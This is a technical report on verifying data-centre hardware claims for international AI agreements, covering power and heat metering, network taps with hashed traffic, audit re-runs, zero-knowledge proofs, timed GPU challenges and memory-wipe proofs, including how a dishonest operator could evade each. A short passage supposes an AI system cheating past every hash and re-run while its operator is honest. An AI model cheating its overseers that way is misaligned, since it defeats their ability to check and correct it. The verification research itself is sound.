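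An accelerator's own power figure fails this test. A circuit on the board measures the current, but the figure then passes through the prover's host and network, where an administrator can replace it. A more accurate circuit doesn't help, because a false figure can look just as precise as a real one.

A verifier can guard against tampering by using its own meter, such as a current sensor around the supply cable, in a sealed box with its own battery, clock, signing key and connection to the outside. The prover can still cut the connection, but the verifier will notice that the readings have stopped. The main remaining risk is electricity that bypasses the sensor, so inspectors have to trace the cables when they install the meter and look for generators and batteries on the prover's side of it.

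| Source of the reading | Where the prover can change it | Is it independent? |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own power figure | Host software, network | No |
| The operator's building-management system | Settings, database, network | No |
| The electricity company's billing meter | Cables around the meter, influence over the company | Usually, if the prover is a private firm; not if it is a state |
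| The verifier's meter on the supply cable | Cables around the meter | Yes, once inspectors have traced the cables |

Some designs fall in between. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. Each server gets a separate management board that starts before the main processor and signs the power readings. The signature protects a reading after it leaves the board, but the measurement still takes place inside a machine that the prover owns. The institute's own security testers will therefore try to fake the power readings, among other attacks. They write their test plan without showing it to Lucid, and before testing begins, the two sides agree to publish the failures as well as the successes.

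The prover also has reason to worry about the meter, because very rapid power readings can reveal details of a computation. A one-minute average is enough to count servers and reveals much less.

### Power accounting

*Power accounting* compares the electricity a facility uses with the electricity its declared machines should use. If *M* is the measured draw, *n* the number of declared servers, *p* the expected draw of one server at its declared workload, and *O* the draw of switches and other equipment, the unexplained gap *G* is

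*G* = *M* − (*n* × *p* + *O*).

At full load, the eight extra servers would add 82 kilowatts, or 6.25 per cent, to the example hall's 1.31 megawatts. If the verifier's estimate is accurate to within 1 per cent, or about 13 kilowatts, the extra servers are easy to detect. An error of 10 per cent could hide 12 extra servers with 96 accelerators.

Lucid Computing wants its testbed to estimate how much computing an H100 has done from the power it used, with an error of at most 10 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that the system meets this target. Estimates that accurate would be enough to tell a busy hall from an idle one, but not to detect the extra servers in the example.

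Ordinary billing meters are accurate to about 1 per cent or better, but *p* and *O* are much harder to know. Servers rarely run at maximum power. If every machine runs at 80 per cent of its maximum, all 136 servers together draw only 1.11 megawatts. The 128 declared servers could draw 1.31 megawatts, so comparing the meter reading with the data-sheet maximum would not reveal the eight undeclared servers.

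Cooling causes a similar problem if the only meter is on the cable into the building. Suppose cooling adds 30 per cent to the servers' consumption on a mild day and 36 per cent on a hot one. The difference is 79 kilowatts, almost exactly what eight servers draw. The verifier should therefore meter the racks and the cooling separately, and inspectors should check that no server draws power from a cooling circuit.

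Taking more readings reduces only random error. The average of 100 independent readings has a tenth of the random error of one reading, but if the verifier has the wrong value for *p*, every reading is wrong by the same amount. The best time to find *p* is during an inspection, when the team can run a known job on the servers it has opened and measure their power draw directly.

### Comparing power with work

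A prover can keep the total power draw constant by slowing the declared machines. Limiting all 1,024 declared accelerators to 620 watts instead of 700 frees enough power for the eight extra servers, so the meter still shows 1.31 megawatts.

The remedy is to compare the hall's power draw with the work it delivers. If the hall draws full power but produces less than 1,024 accelerators should, something else may be using the electricity. Cankaya proposes a fuller version called *resource accounting*. The verifier simulates how much of the hardware's memory, bandwidth and arithmetic capacity the declared jobs would occupy, then compares this with the number of tokens or training updates the hardware produced.

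This comparison has to be quite precise, because chips usually lose less speed than power when their power limit is lowered. Suppose the 620-watt limit slows an accelerator by 4 per cent. The hall's output would then fall from about 2.05 million tokens per second to 1.97 million. Honest operators lose that much to failed jobs, uneven demand and inefficient software. Cankaya describes resource accounting only briefly and leaves the details to other researchers' unpublished work, so it's too early to say whether a verifier could tell if a 4 per cent loss came from theft or inefficiency.

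Even perfect power accounting would miss some false versions of the example claim. A decoy server with a 10-kilowatt heater inside draws the same power as a real one, and can be detected only because it does no computing. Rented machines run on someone else's electricity, so they don't show up in the renter's own power readings.

### Heat, cooling and cameras

Almost all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so measurements from the cooling system can be used to check the power meter. Electricity supplied through a cable that bypasses the meter still heats the building. In a water-cooled hall, removing 1.31 megawatts of heat with a 10-degree rise in water temperature takes about 31 litres of water per second. At the same flow, an extra 82 kilowatts increases the temperature rise to 10.6 degrees.

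A good thermometer can detect a change of 0.6 degrees, but the verifier must also measure the flow, because faster pumps would hide the change. Some heat also leaves through the air and the walls. Heat measurements are therefore more likely to reveal a large hidden supply than to reveal eight servers. The sensors on the pipes also have to pass the same independence test as the power meter.

The cameras covering the doors and racks need the same test, because the prover can replace any footage that passes through its network with old or synthetic footage. Even genuine footage can't show what a chip is computing.

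### Telling training from inference

A claim about hardware may include what the machines are used for, most often whether they are training a model or running a finished one (*inference*). The two tend to leave different traces. In training, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use often rises and falls in step. In inference, power use depends more on when requests arrive. *Workload classification* uses such patterns to infer what a machine is doing.

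Cankaya reports that Hausenloy and Li have built a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude acts as the inspector. Claude reads a record of power, utilisation, memory use, clock speeds and temperature, then gives a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. It classified jobs as training or inference, and also by the size of the model being run.

This kind of telemetry normally comes from the prover's own machines, so a dishonest prover can supply false records of inference while it is training a model. A verifier with only an outside power meter has one reliable signal instead of five, and the prover can change even that one by rescheduling its work.

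Errors are also a problem when the prover is honest. Suppose a classifier judges each hour separately and is right 95 per cent of the time. A hall that runs only inference would then trigger about eight false alarms a week. Such a classifier is useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but it can't prove a violation. The task is easier if the prover declares its schedule in advance, as in Lucid Computing's design, because the verifier then only has to check whether the telemetry fits the declared job.

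Cankaya considers the split between training and inference too coarse in any case, because a state could break an agreement by using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, and the power curve would look the same. He wants evidence that identifies each computation, which he would collect from the network cable.

### What a network tap records

A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable so that a second party can record it. In an AI data centre, that traffic contains customers' messages and trade secrets, which the prover won't hand over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026), a research paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a tap that gives the verifier only hashes of the traffic. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI builds a complete system around this tap, so the two papers are parts of one proposal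 and don't independently confirm each other.

The procedure has five steps:

1. All traffic between the machines and the outside world passes through the tap. Guards and inspectors make sure that there is no other route.
2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, calculates a hash of each group and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The prover keeps the data itself, along with a *manifest* that lists which job each stretch of traffic belongs to.
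4. Days or months later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
5. The prover enters the data into an isolated facility, which checks that it produces the right hashes, re-runs the computation and reports whether the results match.

A hash works here as a *commitment*. It doesn't reveal the data, but the prover can't later find different data that produces the same hash. So the prover has to decide what data to report before it knows which parts the verifier will check.

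Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets, with one token per packet. If a model writes a 120-token answer and then a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. A prover challenged on that hash must produce both prompts and exactly those parts of the answers. Covering more packets with each hash means storing fewer hashes but re-running more computation after each challenge.

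Hashing packets in groups that are too small would expose the prover's secrets. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and identify the token behind each of the prover's hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ inputs in a month, enough to recover roughly seven tokens of ordinary text from a single hash. They suggest sending at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets together.

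Storing the data is cheap. The example hall's link carries at most 125 megabytes per second in each direction, or about 3.9 petabytes a year. At the paper's price of €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the prover could keep a year's outgoing traffic on 141 drives for about €70,000. The proposal's estimate of €22.5 million is for a much larger facility, with 100,000 accelerators and very inefficient message formats. Even that is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

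### What the tap reveals about the hardware

The tap makes undeclared chips less useful because their results have to leave the hall in traffic consistent with the declared jobs. It doesn't count chips, and in the version with extra servers, the 64 additional accelerators can compute freely behind it. But if they serve customers at full load, the hall's total output is more than 1,024 accelerators could produce. If they do secret work, the prover has to keep the results inside or smuggle them out.

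The tap can also expose rented capacity, which the power, heat and inspection methods cannot. Instructions to a cloud provider are part of the hall's outgoing traffic, all of which the prover has to account for. If one group of packets in 1,000 contains such instructions, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the prover has disguised the instructions as an answer to a customer, the re-run succeeds and someone has to notice that the content is odd. The tap cannot detect rented jobs started by a person in an office elsewhere, because those instructions never pass through it.

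Decoys are similar, because the 64 missing chips can run at another site without using the hall's cable. The tap would show only that the hall never reaches its full output.

How closely the tap can monitor internal work depends on where it is placed. Cankaya suggests that for inference, a tap could monitor the external connection of a unit as small as a few hundred accelerators. Training spreads one computation over many more machines, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the much faster internal network. Recording all the internal traffic would be expensive, so he proposes sampling it at random.

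### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

The tap needs a chip to calculate the hashes. A chip built by the prover could hash false data, and one built by the verifier could hide stolen secrets among the hashes. Few rival states would accept either risk, and researchers don't know how to build a complex chip that both sides would trust.

The proposal avoids this problem with an *optical splitter*, a piece of glass that divides the light in one fibre between two. The simplest kind is two fibres fused together. It has no software or electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

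If the verifier supplies the hashing chip, a splitter on the chip's output gives the prover an exact copy of everything it sends. The prover has the original data, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the chip sends the verifier nothing else.

The verifier's chip might still hide a message in the precise timing or colour of the light. The prover therefore adds its own relay, which converts the light to an electrical signal and sends the same hashes in fresh light on a fixed schedule. The relay could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's chip for comparison. This way, each side has to trust only its own electronics and the glass.

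The tap must also remove hidden messages from the outgoing traffic. Network packets contain several fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as the *port number* that identifies a connection. A choice between two port numbers conveys one bit, which at 1,000 connections a second is about 10 megabytes a day. An *active warden* overwrites these fields with random numbers and sends the packets on at fixed times.

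If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could also use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each picks a number and publishes a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

### Re-running the samples

The audit facility is harder to secure than the tap because it handles the prover's models and customer data in readable form and has to run complex software. Cankaya would place it inside the prover's data centre, so that the data never leaves, and give it at least three separate computer systems. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. All the systems receive the same data, and the facility releases a verdict only if they agree.

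Neither side can make its own AI accelerators secure enough for this, so each system pairs a powerful but untrusted commercial accelerator with a small, simple computer that controls it. The small computer gives the accelerator the model and prompt to run but withholds the answer that the prover claims to have received. Without that answer, a rigged accelerator can produce matching output only by doing the calculation.

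A check can fail in three ways. If the prover can't supply data that matches the hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the prover may have described the job falsely, or there may be a technical fault. If the three systems' results don't match each other, one of the systems is faulty or compromised, and the facility releases nothing until someone investigates.

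A verifier could design its system to produce a disagreement that looks like a fault but signals one bit about the prover's secrets. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand how many faults they will accept.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a computation is a clean test only if the same computation always gives exactly the same result. AI chips make this difficult because they round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which token it produces.

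Cankaya argues that inference is nevertheless reproducible if the prover avoids operations whose order depends on chance and records the type of chip, the exact model, how the work was split between chips, the software versions, and the *batch size* (the number of requests the chip processed together). Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. In a separate paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, he reproduced the rounding of a model with 4 billion parameters in software, without the same kind of chip. He describes the program as a proof of concept and hasn't optimised its speed.

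Other methods tolerate small differences. *DiFR: Inference Verification Despite Nondeterminism* (2025) uses statistics to test whether the claimed model could have produced a given text, and can detect when someone has quantised the model. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token of the output. Better predictions leave less room for a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining room at about 0.1 bits per token, which would let the example hall leak roughly 200 kilobits per second at full output.

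Training is harder to reproduce. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But with one common way of dividing a model among the chips in a server, the repeatable settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. The paper proposes writing new software to avoid this.

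### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would make the audit facility unnecessary. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation produced a given result, and anyone can check it without learning the secret inputs. A prover could show that a specific committed model produced a given answer while keeping the model secret, and no machine built by the verifier would handle the data.

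Producing the proof is the slow step. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre accelerator, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one A100 can produce about 108 proofs a day.

Proving everything at that speed is impractical, but random sampling needs far fewer proofs. If the prover dedicated ten chips to the task, about 1 per cent of those in the example hall, it could make roughly 1,080 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent sure that no more than 0.28 per cent of the day's declared requests were false. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to need ten times as much computation. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the 13-billion-parameter models on which researchers have tested zkLLM, so the real figure could be much higher.

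Systems like zkLLM also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the accelerator performed, because they convert the model to whole numbers. A verifier can still tell whether the right model was used, but someone could hide messages in the small differences.

Training has looked even less practical to verify, because Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of around 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could reduce the burden on the training run to between 2 and 10 per cent. The developer would commit to its data, starting model and procedure before training, and publish hashes of intermediate results during it. Network taps would record the traffic between servers. An auditor would then pick a training step and some of its numbers, and the developer would have to prove that those numbers followed from its commitments. If 1 per cent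 of the numbers were wrong, checking 4,605 chosen at random would miss the error only about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

The 2 to 10 per cent figure is an estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model, and nobody has run the whole system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving *backpropagation*, the step that calculates how to adjust a model's parameters, for networks with at least a million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

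### What exists and what is still a design

Many of the components are ordinary products. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. About 100 American telecoms providers have similar equipment for court-ordered wiretaps. But neither use involves a state that built the network and wants to deceive the people monitoring it.

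| Part of the system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and traffic recording | In commercial use |
| Fast hashing circuits | Published designs; Cankaya knows of no product |
| Active warden | A prototype on a network switch at Rice University |
| Complete tap with mutual checks | A design and a software simulation |
| Audit facility with three systems | A design |
| Exact re-run of inference | A proof of concept on a small model |
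| Signed power readings from servers | Planned for Lucid's 16 H100s |

The simulated tap handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly a twenty-fifth the speed of the example hall's modest link. Cankaya and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to be fast enough, and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. In *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction for general readers, Cankaya says that the scheme is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work.

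The engineering firm Amodo Design has graded progress across the field. According to Lucid Computing's summary, the security of the re-run machines, the installation of taps and physical security are all graded "not on track", and nobody has begun adversarial testing of re-execution. Lucid has a motive to emphasise these gaps, because it is seeking interest in a project to fill them, but the table above gives little reason to dispute the assessment. Lucid's own testbed should take 18 months, and the company says the step from two servers to 100,000 accelerators remains unsolved. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gave a more hopeful estimate, that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

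### Objections from readers

In the online comments on Cankaya's draft, one reader argued that exact re-runs would force an operator to freeze its entire software stack, because an update to any component could change the output. Cankaya replied that the common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek had made its latest model's inference fully repeatable for its own reasons. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, and the measured overhead of repeatable training supports that distinction.

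False alarms are another objection to random checks. Cankaya argues that such checks work because a prover who wants to keep its cheating secret can't risk being caught even once. That holds when a hash doesn't match, but he also wants AI inspectors to read the sampled data and judge whether a permitted model served a forbidden purpose. These judgements will sometimes be wrong, so a prover could keep its violations no more noticeable than ordinary errors, and the verifier might learn to ignore the alarms. Cankaya calls for the two sides to agree on how to investigate an anomaly, but his draft doesn't include a procedure. The problem is smaller for a hardware claim, because the verifier mainly needs to know whether a computation took place as declared, not what it was for.

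An operator may be honest while its AI system cheats. The system's traffic could still match every hash and every re-run, because the declared model did produce it. Punishment may not deter the model either, if it doesn't care what happens after it is caught. Network taps would still provide a record that the AI can't rewrite, as long as it has no access to them. But a verifier who checks samples months later can't stop the cheating as it happens, so limits on the outside link matter more here than the audit.

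The broadest criticism is that the system covers only the machines behind a tap. One reader predicted that costly monitoring would drive serious work to unmonitored hardware. Another said the system needs, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method that both sides trust, since a government and its companies could build data centres that the verifier does not know about. Cankaya agreed that this is a very important problem but left it out of his design, and said the solutions looked more political than technical.

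## Timed challenges: making the machine show what it has and that nothing is left over

Meters and network taps record whatever a hall is doing, whereas in a *timed challenge* the verifier chooses the work. It sends the prover an unpredictable task and checks both the answer and how long it took. Like a nonce, the task has to be new each time. It should also be much easier to check than to do, or the verifier would need as much hardware as the prover.

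The verifier has to control the clock. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the run on the remote GPU records its own delays instead. A certificate made of hashes then lets anyone recompute the conclusion from a short summary, without needing a GPU. The hashes show that nobody has changed the summary since, but not that a GPU produced the measurements, so a certificate from a dishonest prover is only a self-report.

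### Four tests for a GPU

Monfared and colleagues designed four tests for a verifier who trusts neither the host nor the GPU. They ran them on NVIDIA's H100 and on the T4, an older and much smaller data-centre GPU. During the tests, they ran language models on the GPU being tested to see whether slower answers would reveal a competing workload.

In a hash puzzle, the GPU has to find an input whose hash is below a set value. The only practical method is to try one input after another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* attempts on average, while the verifier can check the answer with a single hash. Monfared and colleagues used a hash function that also needs memory for each attempt (1 megabyte in their tests) to reduce the advantage of chips built only for hashing. On a T4, a model with 1.1 billion parameters competing for the GPU delayed the answers moderately,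 and one with 7 billion delayed them more.

Hash puzzles are a noisy measure because the time to solve one depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Averaging over *n* puzzles reduces the relative error to 1/√*n*, so the 300 puzzles used in the T4 tests with competing models leave an error of about 6 per cent. An error of that size could easily hide the 6.25 per cent gap that the decoys leave in the example hall. Reducing the error to 1 per cent takes 10,000 puzzles.

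A *verifiable delay function* depends much less on luck. The GPU squares a large number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeats this perhaps a million times. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores can't speed up a single chain. Monfared and colleagues ran many chains at once, 256 in one test, to keep more of the GPU busy. The times varied much less than with hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The squaring runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, so how much a competing model delayed it depended partly on how much that model used the same cores.

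AI models do most of their arithmetic on *tensor cores*, which are circuits for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). To test these, the verifier has the GPU multiply matrices generated from a random seed. On the H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication took about 70 trillion operations. The verifier can check the product without repeating the work, by multiplying each matrix by a random list of numbers and comparing the results. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time and five checks at most one time in 32. Five checks take about a two-thousandth of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. Monfared and colleagues built the multiplication into a puzzle, so the time to solve it again depended partly on luck, but larger competing models still caused longer delays.

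The product is slow to send. It has about a billion entries, or 4.3 GB at 32 bits each, which would take 34 seconds over the example hall's outside link. The prover could instead stop the clock by sending a hash of the product, then send the product itself. The verifier would choose its random numbers only after receiving the hash.

The memory test checks where data is stored. The prover first loads a large set of random data into the GPU's own memory (60 GB in the H100 tests). At an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU has to calculate a hash that combines the nonce with data from many places in the set. If the prover has moved the data into the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower connection. In the tests, this added more than 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. When a 72-billion-parameter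 model was running on the same GPU, there wasn't enough room for both, so part of the data spilled into the host's memory and the answers were noticeably late.

The tests also differ in how much they interfere with an honest operator's work. Monfared and colleagues compared them over ten minutes while language models were running. The three computing tests ran continuously, so they increased power use, took up GPU memory and reduced the number of tokens the models produced. The memory test ran only at random intervals of up to two minutes and had almost no effect on power or speed, but its data occupied 60 GB of memory the whole time. On an H200, that would leave 81 GB for the operator's own work.

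Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators and say these aren't cryptographic proof. They haven't set pass marks for particular hardware or reported rates of false alarms or missed violations. They also accept an answer from another GPU of the same model. To exclude other models, they propose a fingerprint based on how a GPU rounds numbers, which is the same for every chip of one model.

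That exception matters a great deal for a hardware claim, because a signal in optical fibre can reach the other side of the world and return in about 200 milliseconds, less than the delay that reveals misplaced data. A second H100 on another continent could therefore hold the data and respond in place of the first. An H200 can hold two 60 GB sets, so it could also respond in place of a missing chip nearby if the two challenges came at different times. A verifier who wants to count chips should give each one different data, make each set larger than half the chip's memory, and challenge them all at once.

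### Filling the memory

A *proof of secure erasure* extends the memory test to everything a machine can store. The prover fills the memory with the verifier's data. The verifier then asks for random pieces of it, which the prover must return faster than it could recompute them or fetch them from elsewhere. If it succeeds, the machine has almost no room left for anything else. The verifier can thus check that the machine hasn't kept a secret model or the results of a forbidden job. Cankaya's system includes memory wipes as one of its defences against hidden work, and memory challenges as an optional addition to the network taps.

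The simplest way to fill the memory is to send it random data, but filling the accelerators' memory alone would take more than 13 days over the example hall's outside link. The verifier can instead send a short random seed from which the machine generates the data itself. A dishonest prover could then keep the seed, discard the data and regenerate each piece when the verifier asks for it.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, give a way to prevent this. Each piece of data is a hash of its own number and several earlier pieces. The pattern of dependencies ensures that a prover who has discarded data has to work through a long sequence of hashes to recover a missing piece. Let *γ* (gamma) be the smallest number of hashes needed to recover one, and *q* the number the prover can calculate before the deadline. The test is secure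 if

*q* < *γ*.

The prover may still discard some of the data and hope that the verifier won't ask for it. The formula for random inspections applies here too, so a prover that keeps 94 per cent of the data passes 112 random challenges less than once in 1,000 attempts. If it keeps 99 per cent, the verifier needs 688 challenges to reach the same confidence, which takes less than a second at 1 millisecond each.

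### Amodo Design's figures

Bursuc and colleagues had small, cheap devices in mind. Writing for the engineering firm Amodo Design, samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes an attempt to apply the method to a server with H200s. The server's main processor calculated 40.9 million hashes per second. With a deadline of 1 millisecond,

*q* = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes.

The design requires *γ* to be a power of two, and the next one above 40,900 is 65,536. For the GPU's memory, Amodo used a different hash function and a *γ* of 32,768. The processor and the GPU are each better at a different function, which makes it harder for either to recompute the other's data in time.

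Making every stored piece hard to recover requires many intermediate hashes that the machine then discards. A memory of 130 gibibytes (about 140 GB) holds 4.4 billion pieces of 32 bytes. Generating them as a single structure would take 9.1 trillion hashes, about 2,000 per piece, and more than 61 hours on the processor. Amodo therefore divided the memory into small chunks, each just large enough to keep *γ* above the limit. From the resulting speeds, samdorey estimates that the process would take 43 minutes for all the volatile memory (which loses its contents without power) in a GB200 tray, a newer server that combines NVIDIA processors with Blackwell GPUs.

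These figures correct Amodo's first calculation of the wipe time, which left out part of the requirement that the verifier use only pieces that are hard to recompute. That requirement is essential because a prover can safely throw away any piece it can regenerate before the deadline.

The margin is also small. The ratio of 65,536 to 40,900 is 1.6, so a processor that hashes slightly more than 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's could in principle recompute a missing piece in time. Doubling *γ* to 131,072 would double the margin and should add only about 13 per cent to the hashing, because the number of intermediate hashes per piece grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the chunk size. A verifier who isn't sure of the prover's top speed should accept the longer wipe.

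Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's 1-terabyte drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged around 160 mebibytes per second. Filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take roughly 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might help. A weekly 43-minute wipe of volatile memory would take up 0.4 per cent of a server's working time. Including disks that took 24 hours would raise that to 14 per cent. Amodo is therefore also considering partial wipes and data centres that keep storage separate from the servers.

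Some memory can't be wiped because it holds the operating system, the drivers and the erasing program. In an earlier test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. It expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte unwiped on a large system by using a minimal version of Linux. A gibibyte is less than 1 per cent of a single H200's memory, but it can hold more than 250 million tokens of plain text, so a wipe is better at removing a large model than at removing a set of instructions.

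The prover also has to fill all its memory and disks at the same time. If the verifier wipes one disk and then the next, the prover can move its secret data from the second to the first in between. It can also move data to neighbouring servers or network switches, which have memory too, unless they are wiped at the same time. Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe the switches.

### What small devices taught

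Researchers worked on timed tests for small devices long before anyone proposed them for AI accelerators. A cheap sensor or controller often has no secure chip to sign a report, so its owner needs another way to check for malicious software. In *software-based attestation*, the device calculates a checksum of its own memory, reading it in an unpredictable order. Malicious software that has replaced part of the memory has to redirect some of the reads to a clean copy, which should make the answer late.

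SWATT and Pioneer were early systems of this kind. According to Bursuc and colleagues, other researchers found several attacks on SWATT, mainly because its checksum and time limits were rather ad hoc. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) similarly criticizes both systems for having no proven limit on how much work an attacker could hide. Bursuc and colleagues use many short rounds because a small delay is hard to notice in a long test, and the attacker can use any spare time to recompute missing data.

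Doku and Dinda tried to put the checksum on firmer ground. Their device treats its memory contents *v*₀, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on as parts of a polynomial and calculates

(*v*₀ ⊕ *s*₀) + (*v*₁ ⊕ *s*₁)*x* + (*v*₂ ⊕ *s*₂)*x*² + …

The calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. The verifier chooses *x* and the random numbers that determine the values *s*, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. A hidden program takes up space that the original contents need, so it has to swap them in from slower storage on every pass. This adds a delay of at least *P* × *S* / *B* seconds, where *P* is the number of passes, *S* is the number of bytes displaced and *B* is the number of bytes the slower storage delivers per second. The prototype checked 192 kilobytes in about 10 seconds, using 500 passes. Doku and Dinda report that it could detect a single added instruction with very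 few errors.

This security is called unconditional because it doesn't depend on a secret key or a limit on the attacker's computing power. But it does require a fixed clock speed, silent peripherals, a connection with almost constant delay, and hardware the attacker can't modify. An AI operator owns its hardware and can modify it unless someone is guarding it. Even an honest operator's chips change clock speed as they heat up, which can shift the timing enough to make the test unreliable.

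*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) brought software-based attestation to NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU. Its program calculates a checksum over its own code while using as many of the GPU's processing units and registers (its fastest storage) as possible. An altered version that needs one more register has to use slower memory, where an access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. If the correct checksum arrives within the time limit, the verifier can set up a secure channel to the GPU and run its own program there.

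SAGE's verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, in a protected area of an Intel processor, and must know the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed. But a verifier checking a hardware claim is still trying to find out some of these facts. The protected area is also a weak point. Ivanov and colleagues excluded physical attacks on the processor, but a prover that owns the machine can attempt them, as WireTap and TEE.fail showed.

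The erasure methods went through a similar series of repairs. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces them to a 2010 scheme in which the verifier had to send as much random data as the device could hold. A 2011 scheme let the verifier send only a short seed, but its running time grew with the square of the memory size. A 2014 scheme was faster but could prove erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

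Gil-Pons and colleagues also tested seven methods on three microcontrollers. All were feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds, and none was best in every setting. Network speed and the methods' finer details, which theory usually ignores, mattered more than earlier work had suggested. Amodo's trouble with disks is the same problem on a larger scale. The largest microcontroller they tested had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a single H200 has about 320,000 times as much.

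### When another machine answers

Until 2019, every software-based erasure method assumed the device was isolated during the test. A correct and prompt answer shows that some machine had the right data or did the right work, but not which one.

Suppose the 64 accelerators replaced by decoys are 100 km away and the example hall's outside link stays open during the test. A hash puzzle and its answer are only a few bytes each, and the round trip adds about 1 millisecond to a task that may last seconds. The missing chips can therefore do their share of the puzzles, and the hall passes. They can also handle a delay function, or matrices generated from a seed if only a hash is due by the deadline.

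The most reliable remedy is to disconnect the outside link and have inspectors check that no other cable or transmitter is in use. Where full isolation is impractical, Bursuc and colleagues offer a weaker condition, in which the verifier sets a deadline too short for a distant machine to answer. Given signal delay, a 1-millisecond deadline allows help from up to 100 km away, which may include the decoys' chips. A 10-microsecond deadline reduces the limit to 1 km and cuts Amodo's hash budget from 40,900 to 409. The verifier's equipment then has to be inside the hall, and a machine in the building next door may still be close enough to help.

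A task can also require more communication than an outside link can carry. Suppose each server has to send 1 GB of new results to the others after every step. A server in the example hall can do this in about 2.5 milliseconds using all eight of its network cards, while a server that has to use the 1-gigabit outside link needs 8 seconds. This kind of task also tests the claim about how the accelerators are connected, which independent puzzles can't do.

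Short deadlines and heavy traffic don't help against a faster machine in the same room. The minimum number of accelerators in the opening section's formula depends on *r*, the speed of one chip. If the prover secretly installs chips twice as fast as an H200, 512 of them can do the work of 1,024 H200s. SAGE has the same limitation, so Ivanov and colleagues require the verifier to run the checksum on the fastest GPU available. The verifier of a hardware claim therefore needs inspections or signed reports to establish the chip type before interpreting the timing.

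### Can software alone rule out other work?

A more ambitious use of timed challenges would be to show, without special hardware, that a GPU is doing little besides a permitted task. The easiest case is a GPU that is supposed to be idle. The verifier fills the GPU's memory with random data and repeatedly demands a new calculation that uses all of that data. An H200 reads its memory at up to 4.8 terabytes per second, so it needs at least 29 milliseconds to read all 141 GB. If each new challenge arrives as soon as the previous answer is due, the chip has little time or memory left for other work.

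The prover could try to keep the data in the host's memory or have the host's processor calculate the answers, so the verifier would need to choose a calculation for which both are too slow. A simple sum over the data might not be demanding enough, because it leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic circuits unused. A large matrix multiplication looks more promising. An inspector could show that a chip is idle with less effort by switching it off and checking that it stays cold.

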